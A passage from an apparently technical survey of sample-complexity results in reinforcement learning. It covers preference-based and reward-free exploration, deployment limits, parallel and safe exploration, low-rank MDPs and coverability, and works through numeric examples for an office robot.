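Often nobody can write down the reward, but people can tell which of two attempts is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning infers a reward from such comparisons. Earlier algorithms with guarantees alternate between collecting trajectories and asking for comparisons, so a person has to be available throughout. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all trajectories first. Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows:

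1. Explore without a reward and estimate the transitions.
2. In the estimated model, find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. Repeat this N times.
3. Run both policies of each pair in the real environment, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
4. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
5. Find the reward that makes the answers most likely, and plan for it.

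REGIME looks for differences between policies because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward would change neither the answers to these comparisons nor the best policy.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The reward must be linear in d known features, with separate weights for each step, and the answers must follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In this model, a person prefers a trajectory whose total reward is higher by x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 73% for x = 1 and 99.3% for x = 5. Leaving out the horizon and the sizes of the features and weights, REGIME needs

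Õ(κ²d²/ε²) comparisons, where κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R)

and R is the highest possible total reward of a trajectory. (Zhan and colleagues print 2R in the exponents, but their definition of κ gives R.) The theorem also contains a factor of H⁵.

The exponential arises because lopsided comparisons carry little information. The person picks the worse trajectory about once in 150 comparisons when the other is better by 5, and about once in 400 when it is better by 6, so telling the two cases apart takes many comparisons. For R = 1, κ² is 26. For R = 20, which the office robot can reach, it is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound is useless for such errands.

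In a tabular MDP, REGIME needs Õ((S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε²) pairs of trajectories. The first term has a factor of d because the transition estimates must be √d times more accurate. Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with an algorithm that Pacchiano and colleagues published in 2021, which needs the same number of trajectory pairs but asks about every one. By these formulas, REGIME reduces the number of questions by a factor of 1 + S²A/(κ²d). For the office with five reward features, this factor is 29 at R = 1, but at R = 5 REGIME saves only 3% of the questions. With a separate feature for each of the 120 state–action pairs, REGIME asks roughly half as many questions at R = 1. Separating exploration from questioning therefore saves many questions only when the reward is simple and small. Whatever the reward, it also lets several people answer at the same time without waiting for the robot.

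A version for linear MDPs replaces the transition model with regression and explores in the same way as Wang and colleagues. It still needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, regardless of the number of states. It needs many more trajectories than are needed for a known reward function. Their number is of order d⁵/ε² times the logarithm of the size of a grid over policies, and this logarithm adds at least one more factor of d.

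To avoid the exponential in R, Zhan and colleagues also consider comparisons between two actions in the same state. The person compares the reward each action would lead to if the robot acted optimally afterwards. The exponent then contains the largest loss from a single wrong action instead of R. If that loss is 2 units of reward, κ falls from about 5 × 10⁸ to 9.5. But this comparison is harder for the person, who has to know the best continuation after each action. The analysis also assumes that these losses are linear in known features.

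### Learning the reward from labels

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, ask a person the simpler question of whether an action was good or bad. The reward is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The person may answer wrongly, but the probability of answering "good" must be above 1/2 + Δ for good actions and below 1/2 − Δ for bad ones. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin Δ of about 0.3. The algorithm must also be given a class of functions that contains the true answer probabilities.

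After exploration, the algorithm chooses its questions from the recorded state–action pairs. For each pair, it calculates how much two functions in the class can differ there while nearly matching on all pairs already chosen, then picks the pair where this difference is largest. This calculation does not use the answers, so the algorithm can send all its questions in one batch. It then fits a function to the answers and labels an action good if its fitted probability exceeds 1/2.

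For functions with d parameters, the disagreements at the N chosen pairs add up to at most about d√N. They never increase, so the last one is at most about d/√N. Once this is below Δ, the fitted function is on the right side of 1/2 for every recorded pair. This happens after d²/Δ² questions per step, or

Õ(Hd²/Δ²)

in total. The target accuracy ε does not appear, because the learned labels are exactly right and not just approximately right. REGIME cannot achieve this with real-valued rewards, where a small error in the weights remains an error in the reward.

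With ten features, H = 20 and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives about 22,000 questions. With one feature for each of the office's 120 state–action pairs, it gives 3.2 million. A cruder method, which asks 60 times about each of the 2,400 combinations of state, action and step and takes the majority answer, takes only 144,000 questions and gets every label right with probability 95%. Both counts assume that errors are independent. A person who has misunderstood the task will repeat the same mistake, and asking more questions won't correct it.

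The accuracy ε still determines how long the robot has to explore. In the tabular case, Kong and Yang need Õ(H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε) episodes, or about 134 million for the office robot at ε = 1/2. In linear MDPs, they also require nonnegative features. Every state–action pair then behaves like a mixture of a few hidden states, so labels from recorded pairs can be extended to the other pairs. Their planner adds a bonus, but uses a penalty instead when somebody else collected the dataset. The loss then again depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

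In a small simulation using a tabular MDP with a linear reward, the algorithm needed about 70 labels to learn a 0.02-optimal policy, while a learner that did not select its questions needed about 200. At Δ = 0.05, the algorithm needed about 150 labels and 2,000 steps in the environment to learn a 0.01-optimal policy. Kong and Yang leave tests with neural networks to future work.

### Asking questions during learning

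Several later papers return to asking for feedback while the agent learns. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) avoids REGIME's search over all pairs of policies, which is computationally hard when there are many. Its method explores with randomised rewards and leaves the planning to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, much as FRANCIS does without feedback. An improved version collects trajectory pairs in batches and uses optimal experimental design to select the comparisons most informative about the reward, so people can answer the questions in each batch in parallel. In experiments, it was competitive with learning from the true reward and needed few comparisons.

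*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a comparison as a weaker form of whole-trajectory score, and proves the same sample guarantee for both kinds of feedback. *UBP2* (2026) plans with a learned model and uses the model's uncertainty to direct exploration. It starts with no stored interactions, pretrained reward or pretrained model. Its authors consider this a more realistic test of how much feedback a method needs.

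With only one task, such methods can use early answers to avoid irrelevant parts of the environment. REGIME cannot, but its trajectory pairs remain useful for any later reward that is linear in the same features. For a new task, people only have to compare the same pairs again.

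## Exploring under practical limits: few policy changes, parallel agents, safety

The sample complexity bounds so far count only episodes. RF-Express, LSVI-RFE and the single online run of Ridel and Cohen compute a new policy after every episode, and the robot may try any action. A hospital cannot work this way, because new policies in healthcare need extensive testing, ethical approval and regulatory checks, as Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. Once a policy is in use, however, thousands of patients or customers can generate data quickly, so the number of policy changes matters more than the number of episodes.

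### Counting deployments

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts deployments, each a round of data collection with a fixed policy. An algorithm has deployment complexity K if, in every linear MDP, it returns an ε-optimal policy after K deployments with probability at least 1 − δ. Each deployment may collect at most N episodes, where N is polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ) and the algorithm fixes it in advance.

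Without the limit on N, one deployment would always be enough, because the robot could act at random for exponentially many episodes and the planner could evaluate any policy from the episodes that happened to follow it. For the combination lock with 20 doors and four actions, this would take about a trillion episodes.

An older measure is the switching cost, the number of times the learner changes its policy. Chen and colleagues cite work on it from 2019 to 2026. A learner with a low switching cost may check its data after every episode and change its policy at any moment, for example when the amount of data has doubled. Someone therefore has to be always ready to approve a new policy, whereas with deployments of fixed size the dates of the changes are known beforehand.

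Fixed batches work poorly for algorithms that must keep regret low. The first deployment runs without knowledge and may lose a constant amount of reward in every episode. To keep total regret at order √T over T steps, a batch can therefore contain only about √T steps, so the algorithm needs at least about √T deployments, the lower bound that Qiao and Wang report. Reward-agnostic exploration avoids this conflict because the reward the robot misses while exploring does not count.

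### Why exploration proceeds step by step

Suppose a team of robots has solved the first h − 1 doors of the lock. In the next deployment, every robot goes through the solved doors and picks a random action at door h. With 40 robots, at least one almost certainly gets through. The following deployment does the same at door h + 1, so 20 doors take 20 deployments.

The robots could also guess at several doors in a row. Out of a million robots, about four would get through nine unsolved doors, so three deployments would probably be enough for the whole lock. But each extra door per deployment multiplies the batch size needed by four.

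Huang, Chen and colleagues prove that this limit is general. In the worst case, any algorithm for linear MDPs needs

Ω(H / log_d(NH))

deployments, even if its policies are random or depend on the whole history of an episode. Since N is polynomial, the logarithm is small, and the number of deployments has to grow almost in proportion to H. They give the example of a treatment in several stages. If the first stage does not work, patients drop out, and the hospital learns little about the second stage until it has improved the first.

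The bound also applies to ordinary learning with a reward, because knowing where the reward is helps little until the agent has learned to reach the states that lead to it. The bound remains when the transitions are the same at every step, although it falls to about min{d, H}. In the video game Breakout, for example, the rules never change, but a player sees a nearly empty wall only after learning to hit most of the bricks.

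If every deployment must use a deterministic policy, the lower bound rises to Ω(dH). In the lock, all robots in a batch would then try the same action at the same door, so a million episodes would reveal no more than a single episode. The lock could take 61 deployments, which is also the number of episodes a single robot needs. Huang, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the bound with O(dH) deployments and also works without a reward.

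For a known reward, the batch size N is of order H⁹d⁶/ε⁴ with 2dH + 1 deployments and of order H⁵d^3.6/ε^2.4 with 6dH + 1. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, going from 201 to 601 deployments reduces the batch from 10¹⁹ to 10¹¹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The analysis does not settle whether this trade-off is exact.

### Choosing the mix before the deployment

To manage with H deployments in a linear MDP, the learner needs one mix of policies that covers all d directions at step h. It has to find this mix using only data from the earlier steps, because it cannot correct the mix during the deployment. Huang, Chen and colleagues do this with simulated exploration:

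1. For a candidate policy, estimate the average of φφᵀ at step h. Each entry of this matrix is the value of the policy for an artificial reward φᵢφⱼ, so the data from earlier steps are enough to estimate it.
2. Add the estimate to a running covariance matrix, as if the robot had already used the policy.
3. Find the policy with the greatest remaining uncertainty and repeat from step 1. Stop when no policy has much uncertainty left.
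4. Deploy a uniform mix of all the policies found.

The estimates contain errors from the earlier steps. If a direction is so hard to reach that its effect is smaller than these errors, the learner cannot tell whether the mix covers it. The guarantee therefore requires a reachability coefficient

ν = min over directions x of max over policies π of √(E_π[⟨φ, x⟩²])

above zero, where x has length 1 and the worst step counts. This resembles the explorability condition of FRANCIS. The learner has to know ν, and Qiao and Wang give the number of episodes as d³H⁵/(ε²ν²), leaving out lower-order terms.

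Qiao and Wang remove ν from the leading term. Instead of considering all policies, they construct a finite set that contains a near-optimal policy for every linear reward and enough exploratory policies to cover all directions. For each step, they deploy the mix that comes closest to the optimal design over this set. The planner then estimates the value of each policy in a smaller subset and returns the best one. It uses no bonus, so the proof does not need the large grid over bonus functions, which saves a factor of d. Each of the H deployments collects about d²H⁴/ε² episodes, for a total of

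Õ(d²H⁵/ε²).

This is the leading term of CoverTraj, which may change its policy after every episode. But the theorem holds only if ε is small compared with λ⋆, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under the best exploration policy, taken at the worst step. For larger ε, the learner must run the procedure at the largest ε the theorem allows, which adds a term of d⁹H³/λ⋆⁴.

This extra term is large even in the most favorable environment. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1 and λ⋆ cannot exceed 1/d. The extra term is therefore at least d¹³H³, or 10¹⁶ episodes for d = H = 10. The leading term exceeds it only when ε is below about 0.00003. Qiao and Wang acknowledge that finding the mix also takes exponential time in general.

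*Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with a computationally efficient algorithm that needs H deployments and no reachability condition. The algorithm also works through the steps in order, but it shrinks the features φ of state–action pairs that lie in rarely reached directions, so that their uncertainty stays bounded. Multiplying φ by a factor c < 1 multiplies the reward and all transition probabilities by c, as if the episode ended early with probability 1 − c. This is called truncation, and it changes a policy's value only slightly if the policy rarely reaches those pairs. The algorithm uses the data to choose which pairs to truncate.

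The number of episodes is polynomial, but very large. The presentation slides of Zhang, Yang and colleagues give it as

Õ(d¹⁵H¹⁵/ε⁵)

and list the high powers as a drawback. Barnea, Levy and Mansour cite the same result with d⁹ instead of d¹⁵ in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*.

| Algorithm | Deployments | Episodes for d = H = 10, ε = 0.1 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
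| CoverTraj (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | Up to one per episode | 3 × 10¹¹ | None |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | H | At least 10¹⁰ | ν above zero and known |
| Qiao and Wang | H | At least 10¹⁶ | λ⋆ above zero |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | H | 10³⁵ (10²⁹ with d⁹) | None |

The table ignores constants and logarithms, and the entry for Huang, Chen and colleagues also omits lower-order terms. By these formulas, removing the reachability condition reduces the number of episodes only when some directions are extremely hard to reach. Qiao and Wang's bound exceeds 10²⁹ when λ⋆ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and 10³⁵ when λ⋆ is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

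### Many robots at once

Parallel exploration raises the same problem. Suppose m identical robots explore separate copies of a building. In each learning phase, every robot runs one episode with its own policy, and the robots share their data only at the end of the phase. Barnea and colleagues ask how many robots are needed for a given number of phases in a tabular MDP.

With H phases, a simple method uses phase h to learn the transitions at step h. For each state and action, it sends S/ε³ robots with the policy most likely to get there. If that policy gets there with probability at least ε/S, at least about 1/ε² robots arrive, which is enough for a good estimate. States that are harder to reach than this have little effect.

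Barnea and colleagues reduce the dependence to 1/ε² by accepting less accurate estimates for states that are harder to reach. In phase h, their algorithm, H-MARFE, works as follows:

1. In the model estimated so far, compute for each state the policy most likely to reach it at step h.
2. Keep only the states that this policy reaches with estimated probability at least β = ε/(2H²S). For the office robot at ε = 1/2, β is 1/48,000, the same threshold as for significant states.
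3. Assign each robot a random pair of a remaining state and an action. The robot follows the policy for that state and takes the assigned action if it arrives.
4. Estimate the transitions at step h by counting. In the model, all other states lead to an artificial final state.

If a policy reaches a state with probability q, about mq/(SA) of the m robots try each action there, and the estimated transition probabilities have a total error of about √(S · SA/(mq)). A policy encounters this error with probability q, so the state contributes about √(qS²A/m) to the overall error. This contribution is largest for states that are easy to reach, even though their estimates are the most accurate.

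Errors could still build up, because the robots plan their way to step h with an estimated model. Barnea and colleagues warn that the error could double at every step if many rarely reached states entered the estimate. The artificial final state prevents this, and the error then grows by only a fixed amount α per step. After H steps it must still be smaller than β, or the algorithm could not tell which states to keep, so α has to be of order ε/(H³S). Each of the S states may contribute about α/S. Setting √(S²A/m) equal to α/S gives

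m = Õ(S⁶H⁶A/ε²)

robots per phase. For the office at ε = 1/2, this is 7 × 10¹⁷ robots, ignoring constants and logarithms. Barnea and colleagues do not know whether parallel exploration really requires such high powers of S and H or whether they come from the analysis.

Other tabular results suggest that the analysis is at least partly responsible. Yin and colleagues describe the LARFE algorithm, which needs 2H rounds and H⁵S²A/ε² episodes in total, or 46 billion for the office. Barnea and colleagues note that LARFE, unlike H-MARFE, is computationally inefficient. The Frank–Wolfe method of Li and colleagues needs only H + 1 deployments, one for each of its H batches and one for the final dataset, but its guarantee requires far more episodes.

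### The hidden key

Barnea and colleagues prove a lower bound for fewer than H phases using a combination lock with only two states, a good state and a dead end. The agent stays in the good state as long as it follows a hidden key of H actions, and a wrong action sends it to the dead end. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the right action in the good state at the last step.

With a single phase, the robots have to choose their policies before they know anything about the key. Each action matches a randomly drawn key with probability 1/A, so even if the robots coordinate, the expected number still in the good state after h steps is m/A^h. If m is much smaller than A^(H−1), probably no robot reaches the end, and the rest of the key remains unknown.

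Each phase reveals only about log_A m further actions of the key. With ρ phases, the bound is

m = Ω(A^((H−1)/ρ)/ρ),

and it holds even for a fixed accuracy of ε = 0.1. For A = 4 and H = 20, the formula gives the following numbers without constants.

| Learning phases | Robots per phase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 270 billion |
| 2 | 260,000 |
| 4 | 180 |
| 10 | 1.4 |

The change from polynomial to exponential is thus gradual, despite the word "threshold" in the paper's title. Barnea and colleagues point out that H/2 phases are also enough if the algorithm treats two successive actions as one. This gives A² combined actions instead of A, so the algorithm may need about A times as many robots. The lower bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of phases is far below H.

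### Exploring under a safety limit

A dataset that serves every reward must contain information about all parts of the environment, including dangerous ones. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies how to collect such data under a safety limit. A cost function assigns each episode a total cost of at most 1, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most a limit τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used during exploration must be safe.

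Suppose falling down the stairs costs 1 and τ is 0.05. The robot knows what a fall costs, but not which doors lead to the stairs. Any untested action might be dangerous, so the robot cannot guarantee safety from the first episode without prior knowledge. Huang, Yang and Liang therefore assume that it starts with a safe policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, for a known κ. This could be an existing mail route with a 1% risk of falling, so κ = 0.04.

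Their algorithm, SWEET, calculates an upper bound U(π) on the error of the estimated value of each policy π. In the tabular version, U comes from a bonus proportional to 1/n, similar to that of RF-Express. Exploration then works as follows:

1. Follow the mail route until its estimated cost plus U is below τ − κ/2, which is 0.03 here.
2. From then on, consider all policies whose estimated cost plus U is at most τ. Their true cost is also at most τ, because U covers the error.
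3. Run the policy with the largest U among them, update the model, and repeat until the largest U is small.

The limit applies to the average over many possible episodes, so the robot can still fall under what Huang, Yang and Liang call "zero constraint violation". With τ = 0.05, a million exploration episodes could include 50,000 falls.

These occasional risks let the robot learn about dangerous policies. Suppose one policy always ends with a fall. The robot can use it in 4% of episodes and the mail route in the rest, for an expected cost of 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496. SWEET's error bound U is concave, so this mix has at least 4% of the dangerous policy's uncertainty. Once every safe policy, including this mix, has little uncertainty, the dangerous policy can have at most 25 times as much. If even one fall is unacceptable, the robot cannot collect data this way.

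The number of episodes depends on the safety margin Δ, the difference between τ and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. If the later task has no safety limit, tabular SWEET needs

Õ((HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²))

episodes when the total reward is at most 1. Apart from the factor 1/Δ² and the term with κ, this is the bound for RF-Express on the same scale. The user may also give the planner a new cost function and limit along with the reward. The planner then returns an ε-optimal policy among those that satisfy the new limit, but 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²Δ_min²), where Δ_min is the smallest margin that any of the limits may have.

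The title's claim is correct for the dependence on S, A, H and ε if the margins count as constants. However, costs cannot be negative, so Δ is at most τ, and a strict limit makes 1/Δ² large. If no policy is safer than the mail route, Δ is 0.04 and 1/Δ² is 625. For the office robot at ε = 1/2, this raises the leading term from 115 million to 72 billion episodes. An equally small margin in the planning phase raises the term to 4.5 × 10¹³. Part of this increase may come from the proof, because a robot that can take the risk in one of 25 episodes should need only about 25 times as many episodes to collect the same data.

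SWEET computes a new policy after every episode, so a hospital using it would have to approve each one. Huang, Chen and colleagues propose combining safety limits with few deployments, but do not specify how to define safety in that setting.

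## When the features are unknown or the structure is weaker

The guarantees so far require either a small number of states or a linear MDP with known features. A robot that navigates by camera may have neither, because its states are images and the image features that predict where an action leads are unknown. One dataset can still serve all rewards under weaker assumptions, but assumptions about only the optimal values are not enough.

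### When only the optimal values are linear

Let Q⋆ₕ(s, a) be the expected total reward from step h onwards if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. The linear Q⋆ assumption requires vectors θₕ such that

Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩

for the reward that arrives in the planning phase. The learner knows φ, whose length is at most 1, and θₕ has length at most √d. Every linear MDP satisfies this, but the assumption places no direct condition on the transitions. Wang and colleagues prove that it is too weak. They construct deterministic environments, with d polynomial in H, where any learner needs Ω(2^H) exploration episodes to return a 0.1-optimal policy with probability 0.9.

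In the construction, the robot walks through a binary tree of corridors whose layout it knows, choosing left or right at each step. At step H − 2 there are 2^(H−2) combinations of location and action. One combination, drawn at random, leads to a hidden room, and the others lead to a dead end. One of the hidden room's two doors, also drawn at random, leads to a vault with a reward of 0.5.

The features are unit vectors, and any two at the same step of the tree have an inner product of at most 0.01 in absolute value. The number of such vectors that can fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. For H = 40, about a million dimensions are enough for the 275 billion combinations at step 38. Wang and colleagues set θₕ to half the feature vector of the correct choice at step h. The optimal value is then 0.5 along the path to the vault and close to zero elsewhere. They choose the rewards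 in the tree so that these are exactly the optimal values.

A learner that explores for 2^H/100 episodes tests at most 4% of the combinations, so it has probably never seen the hidden room. Once the reward function is revealed, the planner can work out from it where the room is, but not which door leads to the vault. The planner can't explore any further, so if the learner never saw the room, it has to guess the door. Its chance of success is therefore at most 0.04 + 0.96/2 = 52%.

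The same environment is easy for a learner that sees rewards while exploring. At step H − 2, the immediate reward of any choice that leads to a dead end equals its optimal value. About d such rewards determine θ, which reveals the location of the room, and one more episode is enough to test a door. Wang and colleagues cite a general result of this kind from 2013, Wen and Van Roy's polynomial bound for deterministic systems with linear Q⋆ and known rewards. Wang and colleagues listed the known-reward problem with random transitions as open in 2020.

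A simulator that can start from any state also removes the difficulty, at least in deterministic systems. For each step, the learner picks d state–action pairs whose features span all the others, and queries the simulator to see where each one leads. This takes dH queries. The planner then works backwards from the last step, computing the optimal values of these d pairs and extending them to all other pairs by linearity. Without a simulator, the learner would first have to find the hard-to-reach states by exploring.

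### Low-rank MDPs: learning the features too

Suppose the buttons for the two faulty lifts have lost their labels, so the robot no longer knows how likely each button is to call each lift. This is a low-rank MDP. Its transitions have the same form as in a linear MDP, but the learner knows neither the features φ nor the measures μ. The learner receives a set Φ of candidate feature maps and a set Ψ of candidate measures, which include the true ones.

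The number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Order notation often omits this logarithm. It is about 14 for 1,000 candidates of each kind, but for a neural network with a million weights, the corresponding quantity can be on the order of a million.

Block MDPs are a special case in which each observation belongs to exactly one of S hidden states. In the office, every camera image would show one of 30 rooms, but the robot would have to learn which images show the same room. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) writes such an environment as a low-rank MDP with d = SA. This gives 120 features for the office, regardless of the number of images.

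Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues published the first reward-agnostic algorithm for low-rank MDPs, FLAMBE, in 2020. It needs Õ(H²²A⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰) episodes to learn a model whose predictions have an average error of at most ε at each step under every policy. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, reduce this to Õ(H³d²A(d² + A)/ε²). For d = H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from about 10⁴⁴ to 4 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm, RAFFLE, repeats the following loop:

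1. For each step h, run an episode with the current exploration policy up to step h − 1, then take two random actions. Record the transition at step h.
2. Choose the candidates φ̂ and μ̂ that make all recorded transitions most likely.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Λ of the records under φ̂, and set the artificial reward to min{α‖φ̂(s, a)‖_{Λ⁻¹}, 1}, with α of order √(A + d²).
4. In the learned model, find the policy that collects the most artificial reward. Stop if this total is small enough, and otherwise explore with this policy in the next round.

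The estimated features can change each round, so the uncertainty at a single state–action pair may be misleading. Cheng and colleagues prove only that the total artificial reward along a policy's path bounds the model's error, up to a term that shrinks with more data. This is enough for planning, because the estimated value of every policy is then accurate for every reward.

The random actions in step 1 introduce a factor of A, since a random action matches a given policy's action only once in A attempts on average. *Low-Rank MDPs with Continuous Action Spaces* (2023) replaces this part of the argument with a smoothness condition, which extends RAFFLE to continuous actions such as steering angles.

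### Why unknown features cost more

Some dependence on A is unavoidable. Suppose the freight lift always goes to the archive and the passenger lift always goes to the lobby. One of the A buttons calls the freight lift with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others call it with probability 1/2. With labels, the robot can read off the best button, but without them it has to press each button about 1/ε² times, even though d is only 2.

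Cheng and colleagues place choices of this kind at the end of a tree of states and prove a lower bound of Ω(HdA/ε²) when the total reward is at most 1. On the usual scale, this is H³dA/ε², which is the tabular minimum for a known reward, with d in place of S.

They conclude that low-rank MDPs are strictly harder than linear MDPs, by at least a factor of A, but the comparison supports this only when there are many actions. LSVI-RFE has the best upper bound for linear MDPs, with a leading term of d²H⁴/ε². The new lower bound exceeds it once A is larger than dH, which means more than 100 actions when d = H = 10.

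RAFFLE is computationally feasible if its subroutines for finding the most likely candidates and for planning in the learned model are. Cheng and colleagues assume that the planning is efficient. With neural networks, neither subroutine comes with a guarantee. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) therefore measures computation in calls to a supervised-learning routine. Evaluating a policy in a given low-rank model to accuracy ε takes one call with accuracy ε²/H. For harder tasks, the paper lists the best known upper bounds and leaves lower bounds open. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* observes that existing algorithms for low-rank MDPs seem to need considerably more complex subroutines than algorithms for block MDPs do.

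VoX, which Mhammedi and colleagues published in 2023, returns d policies for each step without learning a transition model. For every state that is not too hard to reach, at least one of these policies reaches it with at least 1/(8Ad) of the highest probability any policy can achieve, which is 1/320 for ten features and four actions. *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback* (2024) uses VoX as the first phase of an algorithm for rewards that change from episode to episode.

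### Kernels: infinitely many features

A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two state–action pairs z and z′ are. It corresponds to an infinite list of known features with weights γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ …. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each transition probability Pₕ(s′ | z), as a function of z, has norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space. This rules out functions that depend heavily on features with small weights.

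The maximum information gain, Γ(N), now replaces d, and it grows with the number N of records. If γₘ shrinks like m^(−p) for some p > 1, then Γ(N) is about N^(1/p). With p = 2, a million records correspond to about 1,000 effective dimensions.

If the prediction error is proportional to √(Γ(N)/N), it shrinks like N^(−(p−1)/(2p)). Setting this equal to ε gives a number of records proportional to

(1/ε)^(2 + 2/(p−1)).

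Kayal and colleagues prove this rate with ε/H³ in place of ε for a learner that has a simulator and always samples the most uncertain state–action pair. Without a simulator, their algorithm needs H times as many samples, because each episode targets a single step and adds only that step's record to the dataset.

Using all steps of each episode makes the records depend on one another, although it seems to waste less data. Kayal and colleagues report that this dependence widens the confidence intervals in an earlier method by Qiu and colleagues. If the factor that converts uncertainty into error also grows like √Γ(N), the error is proportional to N^(1/p − 1/2), which does not shrink as N grows when p ≤ 2.

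For the widely used Matérn kernels, the exponent of 1/ε is 2 + D/ν, where D is the number of input coordinates and ν measures smoothness. This matches a known lower bound for single-step problems, so the dependence on ε is optimal in general. With ν = 5/2, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about 9 when there are three coordinates and by 64 when there are ten.

The computations use explicit formulas, and Kayal and colleagues tested the method in simulations. Solving the regression the standard way takes on the order of N³ operations for N records, which is manageable for thousands of records but not for billions. The method must also find the point of greatest uncertainty or the best action, which can be difficult when there are many coordinates.

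### General function classes

In *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022) allow any class F of candidate functions for the expected future reward, subject to conditions that include completeness. Completeness means that if the values at the next step come from F, their expectation as a function of the current state and action must also belong to F. A similar condition applies to differences between functions.

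The second condition limits how often a function that fits the earlier data can fail on new data. The Bellman error of a function is the gap between its prediction at one step and the reward plus its prediction at the next. The Bellman eluder dimension D is the length of the longest sequence of distributions over states and actions in which, for each distribution, some function has a small average Bellman error on all the earlier ones but a large one on that distribution.

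RFOLIVE explores as if the reward were zero everywhere. Its candidate value functions are the differences between functions in F. Every policy has value zero under this reward, so any candidate that predicts a positive total reward must be wrong.

1. Among the remaining candidates, pick the one that predicts the highest total, and run its policy.
2. Find a step where its average Bellman error is large. Collect more records there and store them as a separate dataset.
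3. Discard all candidates with a large average Bellman error on this dataset, and return to the first step. Stop when the chosen candidate's errors are small.

In the planning phase, RFOLIVE adds the real reward to every function in F and discards those with a large error on any stored dataset. It then follows the remaining function that predicts the highest total reward. The proof shows that every bad function g has a corresponding zero-reward candidate with the same average Bellman error and a large positive prediction. Exploration must have discarded that candidate, and the dataset that ruled it out also rules out g.

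If d_F parameters describe the functions and d_R describe the possible rewards, RFOLIVE needs

Õ((H⁷d_F + H⁵d_R) · D²/ε²)

episodes, or A times as many in a version that uses random actions. The result is only statistical. RFOLIVE has to search the whole set of remaining candidates, and Chen, Modi and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this in general.

FRANCIS requires reachable directions and linearly complete features, which make the expected next-state value linear whenever the next action values are. RFOLIVE needs Õ(d³H⁸/ε²) episodes for linearly complete features without the reachability condition, so reachability is not statistically necessary.

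Chen, Modi and colleagues prove that if the learner is given only a set Φ that contains linearly complete features, and not the features themselves, no algorithm can succeed with a number of episodes polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and log|Φ|. This holds even with a simulator, reachable states and a known reward. Unknown features are manageable when they describe the transitions, as in a low-rank MDP, but not when they only satisfy completeness.

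### Coverability

Each of these classes comes with its own assumptions and proof. Coverability is a measure of difficulty that applies to any environment. At step h, it is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ satisfies

dₕ(s, a; π) ≤ C · μ(s, a)

for all states, actions and policies. This is the best possible coverage ratio, but μ need not come from any policy. The best μ is proportional to the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair, so C is the sum of these probabilities.

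In the building with three rooms, these probabilities are 0.99 for the lobby, 0.5 for the mail room and 0.01 for the archive, so C = 1.5 for the rooms. The tree of corridors has 2^(H−2) combinations at step H − 2, and the robot can reach any of them with certainty, so C = 2^(H−2). C can be this large even when the optimal values are linear, which is why linearity of the optimal values is not enough.

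Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, list upper bounds of SA for block MDPs with S hidden states and dA for low-rank MDPs. The number of observations appears in neither. They turn coverability into a target for exploration, called L₁-Coverage. For a mix p of policies, it is the maximum over π of

Σ dₕ(s, a; π)² / (dₕ(s, a; p) + λ · dₕ(s, a; π)),

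where a small λ > 0 lets the learner neglect places that p visits far less often than some policy could. The squared occupancy turns the coverage ratio into an average along π's own path, so a poor ratio in a room that π rarely visits hardly matters. In the three rooms with λ = 0, the best mix tries the archive door half the time and achieves 1.34, while its worst single ratio is 2. Amortila and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is never above C.

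They also show why a low value is useful. If Ψ is the L₁-Coverage of p, then any error function g with values between 0 and B satisfies

E_π[g] ≤ 2√(Ψ · E_p[g²]) + ΨλB.

A planner with small squared errors on data from p therefore has small errors under every policy.

When the environment is known and a suitable μ is available, a simple loop finds a good mix. It repeatedly looks for the best policy for the reward

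1 / (C + Σ dₕ(s, a; πᵢ)/μ(s, a)),

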